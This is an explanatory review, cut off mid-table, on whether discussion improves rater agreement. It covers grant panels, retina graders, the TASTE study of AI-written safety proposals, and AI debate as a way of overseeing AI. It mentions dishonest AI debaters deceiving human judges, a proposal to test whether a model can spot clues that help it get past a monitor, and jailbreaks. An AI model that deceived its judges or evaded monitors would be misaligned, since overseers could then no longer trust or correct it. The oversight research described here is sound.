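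Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's Research Council for Health. Pier and colleagues report that discussion did not make the reviewers' independent evaluations more reliable.

Pier and colleagues used more panels and recorded what people said. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four mock NIH panels, which reviewed grants from a pool of 25 real cancer research applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if scores agree perfectly, 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than that.

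| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers before discussion, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Assigned reviewers after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply. The typical gap between the highest and lowest scores from the three assigned reviewers fell from about two points to about one or less. The procedure explains some of the whole panel's agreement, since members knew the range in which they were supposed to score.

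Agreement between panels did not improve. For the applications they discussed, it was close to zero both before and after discussion. The reported fall from 0.231 to −0.052 is misleading because the first figure includes applications that the panels later left out of discussion. There is some evidence that discussion pushed the panels' scores further apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change of borderline statistical significance.

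An invented example shows how this can happen. Two panels score the same application, and their members start with identical scores.

| | Scores before discussion | Average | Scores after discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Panel B | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The enthusiast was the better speaker in panel A, and the critic was in panel B. The members of each panel now fully agree and may feel they have found the right score. But the applicant's chances depend on which panel read the application. If the funder had averaged the scores without a meeting, both panels would have given it a 4.

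Something similar happened to one of the real applications. In two panels, the assigned reviewers gave it the same average preliminary score of 3.0. After discussion, one panel's average was still 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers announced a 4, then changed it to a 5 after the chairperson remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems.

The chairperson had given an opinion about what a 4 should mean, but no new fact about the research. Pier and colleagues call such remarks "score calibration talk" and counted 71 instances. Panels whose members challenged each other's scores more often also changed their scores more often, although four panels are too few to establish a link. If each panel works out its own meaning for the numbers, its members will agree more with each other but not with other panels. Some of the disagreement between panels may be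 harmless, because a panel that is equally strict with every application still ranks them in the right order.

Doctors who review the quality of medical care show the same pattern. According to *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), Hofer and colleagues (2000) found that two reviewers who discussed a case agreed more with each other afterwards, but no more with reviewers from other pairs.

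The applications in the mock panels were unusually good, since NIH had funded all of them either immediately or after a revision. When proposals differ little in quality, even sensible reviewers will seem to agree very little, because most of the variation in scores comes from the reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) urges caution about a finding of zero agreement in a mock review of top-quality proposals. The narrow range of quality could explain the low agreement between panels, but not why discussion greatly increased agreement within each panel without increasing it between panels.

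Some grant reviewers disagree less. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined European Union research grants, for which about three experts score each proposal separately and then meet to agree on a score. Their separate scores were close to each other and to the agreed score. Here the funder could have averaged the first scores and reached much the same result.

It is also hard to avoid disagreement by choosing different reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and examined factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several were associated with how much reviewers disagreed, but most of the effects were small.

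Some disagreement is also useful. *Registered report protocol* points out that no reviewer knows a whole field, and that funders want experts who bring different knowledge. Scores that converge after discussion can hide somebody's serious doubts, as yes-or-no votes can.

### Whether the first speaker sways the others

Panels might disagree with each other because each follows whoever speaks first. If so, a company could improve discussions just by changing who speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers write separate reviews and then discuss each paper online.

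The researchers chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had differing reviewer scores. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Because they asked both reviewers to take part in every discussion, the two groups differed in speaking order but not in who spoke. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

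The requests strongly affected who went first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The opening reviewers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is best.

If the first speaker swayed the others, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted fewer, 21% compared with 25% of the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122; 95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher). The first speaker could still have slightly more influence than this suggests, because many reviewers ignored the request to go first, but a strong effect is unlikely.

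Reviewers in both groups moved their scores slightly towards the initial average, and the average barely changed.

Earlier studies found that the first proposal made in a discussion often predicts the group's decision. Stelmakh and colleagues note that in some of these studies people chose when to speak. Someone who volunteers to go first may also be more assertive, and could win the argument whenever they spoke. The ICML reviewers had also submitted scores before the discussion, and could read each other's reviews before anyone posted a comment. Raters who start talking before they have formed an opinion may be easier to sway.

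The trial does not show whether discussion improved the decisions. Reviewers could discuss every paper, so there was no comparison group without discussion, and nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

### Retina specialists and the grades they changed

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage from photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot and is easy to miss.

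Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, wanted reliable grades for testing an AI system. Three retina specialists graded the photographs separately, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The researchers compared this consensus with a majority vote of the same specialists' first grades, a fair baseline that most of the grant studies lack.

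The table shows the results for 1,813 photographs. The middle column gives the share of eyes with moderate or worse disease that each method identified, and the last column gives the share of the other eyes that it correctly rated below that level.

| | Moderate or worse disease identified | Other eyes correctly graded as less severe |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
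| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |

Of the 210 eyes with moderate or worse disease, majority vote identified 11 percentage points more than the average specialist did. Discussion identified the remaining 25 eyes (11.9%), 22 of which the majority had graded as having no disease. Discussion also removed ten false alarms. In total, it changed 113 of the 1,813 grades, making 97 more severe and 16 less severe.

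Some of the first grades were wrong because dust or marks on the camera lens looked like disease. The specialists also confused microaneurysms with small haemorrhages, which can change whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. Krause and colleagues report that discussion was critical for correcting such mistakes.

They did not count how many of the specialists' changes had each cause, but they did count the causes of disagreement between the specialists and a separate group of three ophthalmologists, who are eye doctors with less specialised training. The ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences, confusion over marks that were not disease for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%.

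These figures treat the specialists' consensus as correct, so they could not have shown the majority vote to be more accurate, however bad the discussion was. If one specialist had talked the other two into a wrong grade, the study would have counted their original majority grade as the mistake.

The specialists also settled some of the definitions as they went. The official scale did not say clearly whether certain photographs with many haemorrhages should count as moderate or severe. Once the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries, many of their disagreements disappeared. Their first grades in such cases were not necessarily wrong, because the boundaries had not yet been set. A panel that rates AI outputs might likewise agree on what counts as a "minor" error, and a second panel might define it differently.

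One result suggests that the consensus captured real disease. Krause and colleagues trained versions of their AI system on sharper and less sharp photographs, using grades from other people, and scored how well each version picked out eyes with mild or worse disease, with 1 as a perfect score. Sharper photographs raised the score by less than 1% when the researchers treated the specialists' first majority as the truth, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus. Sharper photographs show small lesions better, so the specialists had probably agreed on lesions that most of them had missed at first. Pressure to conform would not have made their grades fit the fine detail better. The evidence is indirect, though, and the researchers had adjusted the system using grades from similar discussions.

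A second panel of specialists would have made a better test. If two panels had graded the same photographs and their consensus grades had agreed with each other more closely than their majority votes did, the improvement could not have come from conventions particular to one panel. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels as a next step.

The procedure also could not correct mistakes that all three specialists made. They discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so if all three had missed the same lesion, their wrong grade became the official one. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes a partial remedy. To check for swelling near the centre of the retina, specialists regraded every image on which a human grader and an AI system disagreed, along with a random 5% of those on which they agreed.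 Two specialists graded each image separately up to three times, and a senior colleague settled any remaining disagreements. A company could check a random sample of its raters' unanimous verdicts in the same way.

Experts who make the final decision may also disagree with each other. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) studied how people label errors in medical text, as part of work on detecting false statements by AI. The first annotators mostly marked passages as free of errors, while the medical experts and fact-checkers who adjudicated mostly marked them as containing one. Within each group, people often gave the same label, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance. For example, if two experts each marked 90% of passages as containing an error, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance alone, so even 85% agreement would give a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.17.

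### A lesion in a photograph and the promise of a proposal

A retina specialist who spots a microaneurysm can point to the dot, and her colleagues can enlarge the photograph and look. If one of them thinks it is dust, they can check whether the same spot appears in other pictures from that camera. The right answer is therefore fairly demonstrable in many of their disagreements, even though none of them can examine the patient. As with the logic puzzles, one specialist who is right can convince two who are wrong, whereas a majority vote would overrule her.

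Grant reviewers can also point to some things that the rest of the panel can confirm. One may notice that a proposed drug trial has no control group, and another may know of a paper that has already answered the question. But the panel still has to decide how much the missing control group matters compared with an original idea and a strong team, and nothing in the proposal settles that. The retina specialists had the same difficulty with the boundary between moderate and severe disease, and could resolve it only by agreeing on a rule.

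The merit of a proposal also depends on research that nobody has done yet. *Registered report protocol* quotes an evidence review that concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of future research performance, partly because reviewers agree so little. A funder that waits for results can see how the projects it funded turned out, but it will seldom learn what the rejected ones would have achieved, so it has only part of the evidence it needs to judge its panels.

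## Researchers who discuss AI-written research proposals

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty as grant panels when they judge research proposals, and AI systems can now write proposals much faster than anyone can try them out. In *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether discussing such proposals brought researchers' preferences closer to those of colleagues outside the conversation. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI models can judge safety research well enough to help automate it, so they needed human preferences they could trust.

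### Scoring alone, then talking in pairs

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the four-month fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals of about 280 words each for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether an AI model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as response delays, that would help it get past the monitor.

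Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each read the three proposals alone, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. After the discussion, each researcher revised their own scores and did not have to agree with their partner.

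The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, doubted that this was enough time for a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the opposite pair. Deferring to a partner should not raise agreement between the pairs, but noticing the same flaw should. Discussion in the mock grant panels had failed this kind of test, because it raised agreement within panels but not between them.

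### Separating discussion from confidence

Before discussion, researchers agreed with the opposite pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. The study's headline figure of 68% after discussion counts only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. For proposals that answered the same question, the table separates the change after discussion from the change due to counting only confident preferences, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

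| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which fell from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence, a change small enough to be chance. Selecting strong-confidence preferences without discussion raised agreement to 59%, and doing both raised it to 68%.

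Discussion may have improved the researchers' opinions less than it helped them see which ones to trust. Before discussion, preferences held with strong confidence agreed with the opposite pair 59% of the time, and the rest did so 52% of the time. Afterwards the figures were 68% and about 44%. The researchers rated their confidence again after talking, so someone who learned that a technique was less well tested than she had thought could lower her rating. A company could use this by training on the confident preferences and sending the other items elsewhere, but it would keep only about a fifth of the comparisons.

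The evidence for even this much is weak. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement was nine points higher after discussion, but with so few comparisons, chance could easily produce a difference that large. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons after discussion. Her confident preferences after discussion matched the opposite pair 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all her preferences before it. Most of the larger gains came from researchers with only a few comparisons each.

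A larger set of comparisons gives more support for discussion. Because the researchers scored every proposal on the same scale, Baig and colleagues could also compare proposals written for different questions. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement on these comparisons rose from 54% before discussion to 64% after it. For pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose from 59% to 79%. Among weak-confidence preferences, discussion made no difference to agreement in either case. The 64% comes from 830 comparisons, but they reuse the same scores many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 830 separate judgements.

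Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion did better than combining the partners' scores without a conversation. They took the preferences in which a researcher had been strongly confident at the start and averaged that researcher's scores with the partner's. Agreement with the opposite pair was 57%, no better than without averaging, compared with 68% after discussion. This suggests that the conversations added something beyond a second opinion. However, the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, and the two figures cover partly different sets of proposals, because the 57% is for researchers who were confident before talking and the 68% is for those who were confident afterwards.

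### How 92 comparisons reached 77% agreement

Baig and colleagues built their test for AI models from pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 resulting pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, the researcher's preference serves as the correct answer.

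Most of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often nobody else had scored both. To estimate agreement, the team randomly picked one score for each proposal from the opposite pair of researchers and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did 77% of the time, excluding seven proposal pairs where this method gave no winner. Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement using a more common method, which counts only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the 92 proposal pairs.

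The 77% agreement depends partly on four proposals that still appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, agreement was about 70%. If nearly everyone thinks a proposal is poor, each pair that contains it adds another easy agreement.

The team also excluded judgements on 24 further questions, which used published papers instead of human proposals as the starting point and involved only four of the ten researchers. Baig and colleagues considered these data lower in quality because agreement was much lower. There may have been good reasons for the low agreement, but excluding data because of it makes a method for raising agreement look more dependable than it is.

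A company also could not expect 77% agreement on its ordinary work, because the filters selected cases where a confident researcher saw a wide gap in quality. Those cases should be among the easiest to judge.

The AI models did worse on the same 92 pairs. The best of the 19 tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The models had no chance to discuss their answers, though. After a reader on LessWrong pointed this out, a member of the team accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

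### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility or novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
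| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge cause about a quarter of the disagreements. A partner can often correct a misreading by pointing to the sentence, or fill a gap by naming a paper. Such corrections could also bring separate pairs closer together. If one person in each pair has overlooked the same control experiment, their partners can point it out, and all four researchers will then judge the proposal knowing about it.

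Different expectations and priorities account for another 44%, and in these cases a partner can point out much less. In one conversation, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, leave detectable traces. One thought it was a simple and necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons, but the first researcher raised the rival's score only to match her favourite's and still ranked her favourite slightly higher, and the second kept his original order.

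These percentages are approximate, because the same AI model summarised the conversations, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one. They also don't measure how often discussion settled each kind of disagreement.

Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, to reduce disagreements about what will work. Specialists should make fewer mistakes about earlier research. But they may also share their field's assumptions, and so agree more without necessarily predicting results better.

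### No results to check the preferences against

Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which produced useful results, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. Comparing separate pairs rules out deference between partners as an explanation, but it does not rule out errors shared by all the researchers, who came from two AI safety organisations and used the same scoring guide. Koriat found that people tend to feel surest of popular answers, even when those answers are wrong, so keeping only confident preferences could raise agreement by selecting popular opinions. Discussion could also move separate pairs towards the popular opinion if the more confident partner usually wins the argument.

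Running the projects would be a better test. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have assessed ideas by the results of experiments. A company could run a sample of the proposed projects, including some that the researchers rejected, and check whether the researchers' preferences after discussion predicted the results better than their preferences before it. This would be expensive, since each project is meant to take two people about four months. It might also take years to learn whether work on the risks of future AI systems had been worth doing.

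The AI also did not clearly know more than its raters, unlike the AI in AISI's version of the problem. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. The guide described a 2 as good for an AI but weak for a person, and a 3 as the level of a research trainee. Only 20 of 1,071 scores were a 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. In December 2025, the team had also entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's real selection process without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them, but one came last and the other 37th out of 74. The researchers had difficulty because they could not foresee the results of the proposed research, and they would have had the same problem if a person had written every proposal.

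It is easier to show that a mathematical proof is wrong than that a research proposal is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

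Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that experts found it. Whoever found it could point to the faulty line, and anyone able to follow the argument could check it, but a researcher who doubts that a proposed technique will work in new settings has no such line to point to.

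### Discussion about how AI should behave

Some questions about AI outputs have no correct answer. In *STELA*, Bergman and colleagues (2024) held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about their priorities and concerns when using AI systems. The study's central question is whose values and norms AI should follow, and how to decide this. Agreement between the groups would show that they want the same thing, but disagreement would be just as informative.

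Discussion can still be useful here. Bergman and colleagues conclude that talking about AI outputs helps bring out opinions people may not have put into words. *CALMA* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that aggregate preferences, and cites researchers who recommend keeping each rater's label so that averaging does not hide cultural differences. A company that wanted to know what different communities value would lose that information if it pushed them towards a consensus.

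Some of the disagreements about research proposals were partly about what the researchers valued. When one researcher cares more about novelty and another about laying foundations, even the results of both projects might not settle which proposal was better. A company would have to decide how much novelty matters to it and tell the raters before asking them to resolve such a dispute.

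## One judge listening to two AI debaters

Raters who discuss an AI's work can pool only what they know. The AI may know more, and a company could draw on that knowledge by having two AI systems argue about the work in front of one rater, who acts as judge and decides alone. She may hear reasons that her colleagues could not have given her, but the systems may be trying to mislead her.

### The rules and the incentive to be honest

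*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards each system for winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have been confident but wrong after any of these statements, because she didn't know what the other side could say next. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change her mind.

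Bob wins by exposing Alice's mistakes, so Alice does best to say nothing that he can expose. If "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this premise as something to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Debate can also shrink a large problem until a judge can check it. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she has to claim there are 75 between 500 and 1,000, when there are 73. Bob disputes that count, and she has to split that range in turn. After about ten splits, they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can work out. For primes below a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

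Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If there is no opponent and the judge just checks one system's answer, the judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. They call this an analogy, because people are not algorithms and trained AI systems do not play perfectly.

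In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original argument also assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Under their revised rules, an honest debater can always succeed with a manageable number of steps, even if her opponent uses exponentially many.

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment in which the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try each of the nine wrong digits. The liar had to name a digit before the game began. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time, because the liar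 could change its answer to suit the pixels already shown.

In a debate, only the judge has to learn anything, and a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses. Raters discussing a question among themselves may change their minds, and much of the benefit in the logic puzzles came from people doing so.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers assign the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater cannot tell true outputs from false ones and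 nobody points out the lies.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the same kind of exchange as a judge in consultancy. But an ordinary AI model is usually right more than half the time, while a judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right only 50% of the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 84% of the time, the same judge would be right 84% of the time. Researchers call this version open consultancy, and some later experiments with people, including those in *Confirmation bias* (2025), have used it instead.

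If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, this therefore shows that an opponent protects them from an adviser who often lies. To show that debate is worth having, a study should also find that judges do better with it than without any AI arguments.

### Questions about a story

Debate failed that test in the first experiments with human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write the arguments, to create examples that AI systems could later learn from. Professional writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, using up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer.

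About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story. Adding the quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement (71.7%). In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them.

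One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counterarguments. Their 16 carefully selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. With arguments and counterarguments, they were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%. With only the story and quotations, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. The differences were not statistically significant and gave no sign of a benefit.

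Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judge altogether. Their debaters were also people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. The debaters could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and lost a small part of her score for each extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier failures to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and judges who could not read the story.

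When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the students did. When it argued for the wrong answer, it deceived judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

AI debaters soon did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of question. The model wrote up to 16 arguments for each turn, and the researchers used the one that another AI rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 people who had passed a test phase.

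| Who argued | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and researchers (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Adding more unaided judges could hardly have raised accuracy from 60% to 88%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would need more than 30 of them to reach 88%. But judges who have not read the story have little to go on except the wording of the two answers, so the same wording would mislead many of them, and a vote would be less accurate than it would be with independent errors.

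Khan and colleagues also found that debaters who were better at persuading AI judges made those judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive skill helped both sides of a debate, but it helped the side with the right answer more. A consultant with the wrong answer faces no opponent to correct it. The mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined fit this account. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and stronger debaters should make that mistake less often.

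Khan and colleagues found that people who only read a finished debate were as accurate as people who could question the debaters. The judges' confidence helped indicate which verdicts were right. Judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### What a hidden text makes easy

In these experiments the judge lacks the document but can understand it. If Bob quotes the sentence in which the spaceship agrees to turn back, she can read it as well as he can. The software guarantees that the quote is real, so he cannot invent evidence. Once somebody finds the right passage, the right answer is often easy to demonstrate, and each debater has a strong reason to look for passages that favour its own side. In groups whose facts were divided among the members, by contrast, people tended not to mention facts that counted against the option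 they preferred.

AISI's question concerns an AI that knows more about the task than its raters and may also reason better. Because AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge as a temporary substitute, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". But if a judge cannot follow a step in a proof, quoting it to her will not help. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and their dependence on verified quotations, without which a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

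In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with AI models in every role and weaker models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and university-level science, everyone saw the same material, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were more capable.

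Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except for the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Of the two judges that Kenton and colleagues considered most relevant, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain significantly. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse with debate than without it. The researchers suspect that training had prepared these 2024 models to answer questions rather than judge arguments.

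Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence. A company that can give its raters the relevant document or a search tool should probably do that first.

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one AI picks the answer it believes and an opponent has to argue against it. In open consultancy, wrong answers convinced the judge as easily as right ones. In open debate, the judge rejected somewhat more right answers but was much better at noticing wrong ones. Overall accuracy can hide the value of this trade-off when the AI is usually right, because a small loss on the many right answers can offset a large gain on the few wrong ones.

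| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 90% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 16% | 11% |

The judge makes slightly more mistakes after debate but accepts wrong answers less often. A company that rewards the AI for accepted answers would therefore reward wrong ones less often, which matters because each such reward makes the AI more likely to repeat the mistake.

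### When a critic helps

Newer models have done better on tasks where the judge can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler kind of debate on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One AI proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic then either agrees or disagrees, so neither side has to defend a claim it considers false. A weaker AI decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compared this with open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

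The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
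| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A good critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. Goldman's novice can likewise examine an expert's argument or merely note which side the expert is on.

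Five pairs cannot establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. Each pair also met either both conditions or neither, so the experiment does not show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues suggest a useful test, in which a company checks beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge on items with known answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The same test would make sense for human judges, who may be even more inclined to accept a capable AI's claims without checking them.

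Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds had no significant effect. For these models, the benefit seems to come from a second opinion with specific objections, with little added by the back-and-forth.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People have views on many subjects, though few have any on the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Among other remedies, they suggested taking a majority vote of several judges.

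Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, of whom 34 held mainstream scientific views and 34 were sceptics. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite reference sources. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

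| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
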